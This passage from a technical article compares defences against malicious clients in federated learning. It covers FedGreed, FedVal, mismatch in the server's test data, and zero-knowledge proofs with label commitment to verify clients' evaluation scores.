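| MNIST | 96.81% | 32.39% | 67.88% | 18.39% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 82.66% | 1.84% | 52.32% | 11.48% |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.47% | 9.35% | 17.42% | 15.28% |

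FedGreed failed in some easier cases. Its accuracy was only 19% on Fashion-MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10 when three clients added random noise to their updates and the data varied strongly between clients. Multi-Krum reached 80% and 24%, though it was given the number of attackers. Kritharakis and colleagues explain that a client with only a few classes of images produces a model that does badly on the server's data, which covers all the classes. A noisy update can then look as good as an honest one.

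These tests favoured the server. Kritharakis and colleagues gave it half of each benchmark's official test set, or 5,000 labelled images, drawn from the same source as the clients' data. A real server may have data from only one hospital or one kind of phone, and then δ can be large. Suppose half of the clients' images were taken at night, but only 10% of the server's were. Model A has an accuracy of 0.95 by day and 0.60 by night, and model B has 0.88 and 0.84. The server chooses A because A's accuracy on its data is 0.915 and B's is 0.876, but on the clients' data A's is 0.775 and B's is 0.86. This choice lowers the clients' accuracy by 8.5 points even though nobody lied, and collecting more of the same images wouldn't help. If the server instead averaged the accuracies reported by 100 evaluators, it would take eight liars to do that much damage.

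*FedVal* (Valadi, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) deals with one kind of mismatch by scoring each class separately on a balanced test set. In every class, an update with average loss gets nine points. It loses at least three points for each mean absolute deviation by which its loss exceeds the average, and gains points in the same way for a lower loss. Differences count more in classes where the models do badly overall. The points determine the update's weight, so one of the few clients with data from a rare class gains influence, whereas a rule that removes outliers might drop it.

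Valadi and colleagues report good protection with 80% of participating clients malicious, and say that ten test examples per class can be enough. For CIFAR-10 that is 100 images, enough to expose a ruined update but too few to separate two good models, as with an evaluator's own small test set. The average loss also includes the malicious updates, so one attacker could raise it by sending a terrible model, making other malicious updates look acceptable. Valadi and colleagues consider this mostly irrelevant for classification because the loss is bounded, but cross-entropy is bounded only if the server caps it.

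### Proving that a score is correct

If the server has no suitable data, it could ask evaluators to prove that they calculated their scores correctly. Mugunthan and colleagues mention two proposals, from 2018 and 2019, to test models directly on a blockchain. The test set stays hidden at first and is later made public, so everyone can verify that it is the one originally promised. Because the data becomes public and the computation is expensive, these schemes suit only small models and data that isn't private.

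A zero-knowledge proof would let the server check a client's score without seeing any of the client's data. The client first publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from its dataset that it can't later match to different data. After testing a model, it sends the score with a cryptographic proof that the model gets this score on the committed data. Producing the proof takes far more computation than the test itself, which is a serious obstacle for phones and large models.

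Such a proof rules out invented scores and can confirm how many examples the client used. It can't show that the examples are real, that their labels are correct or that they represent the client's data. *CrowdGuard*'s trusted hardware has the same limitation. A client that sees the candidates before it commits can cheat with genuine data. From 1,000 real images, it might pick the 40 that the 0.70 model gets right and the 0.90 model gets wrong. The worse model then scores 1.00 and the better one 0.00, both with valid proofs. The client has as much influence as if it had made the scores up.

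Clients should therefore commit to their labels before they see any candidate models. They can still commit to false labels, but this has little effect when the system averages accuracies. If there are ten classes and every label is wrong, a model matches a label only when it makes that particular mistake. If mistakes are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, the model with 0.90 accuracy scores about 0.011 and the one with 0.70 accuracy scores about 0.033. Each liar then favours the worse model by only 0.022, so more than 90% of clients would have to lie for the system to choose it, compared with 17% when they can report any score.

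A plurality vote loses this protection, because the 0.70 model scores higher on the false labels and each liar's vote for it counts in full. Early commitment is also much less effective if the attackers can submit their own candidate. They can train it to memorise the false labels on their committed images, so it scores close to 1.00 on them while other models score close to zero.

A trusted third party, such as a laboratory that issues test results, could sign each record it creates. The system could then require proofs to use only signed records, which would exclude invented examples and altered labels. A client could still leave out records that don't suit it, unless the third party also confirmed how many records there should be.
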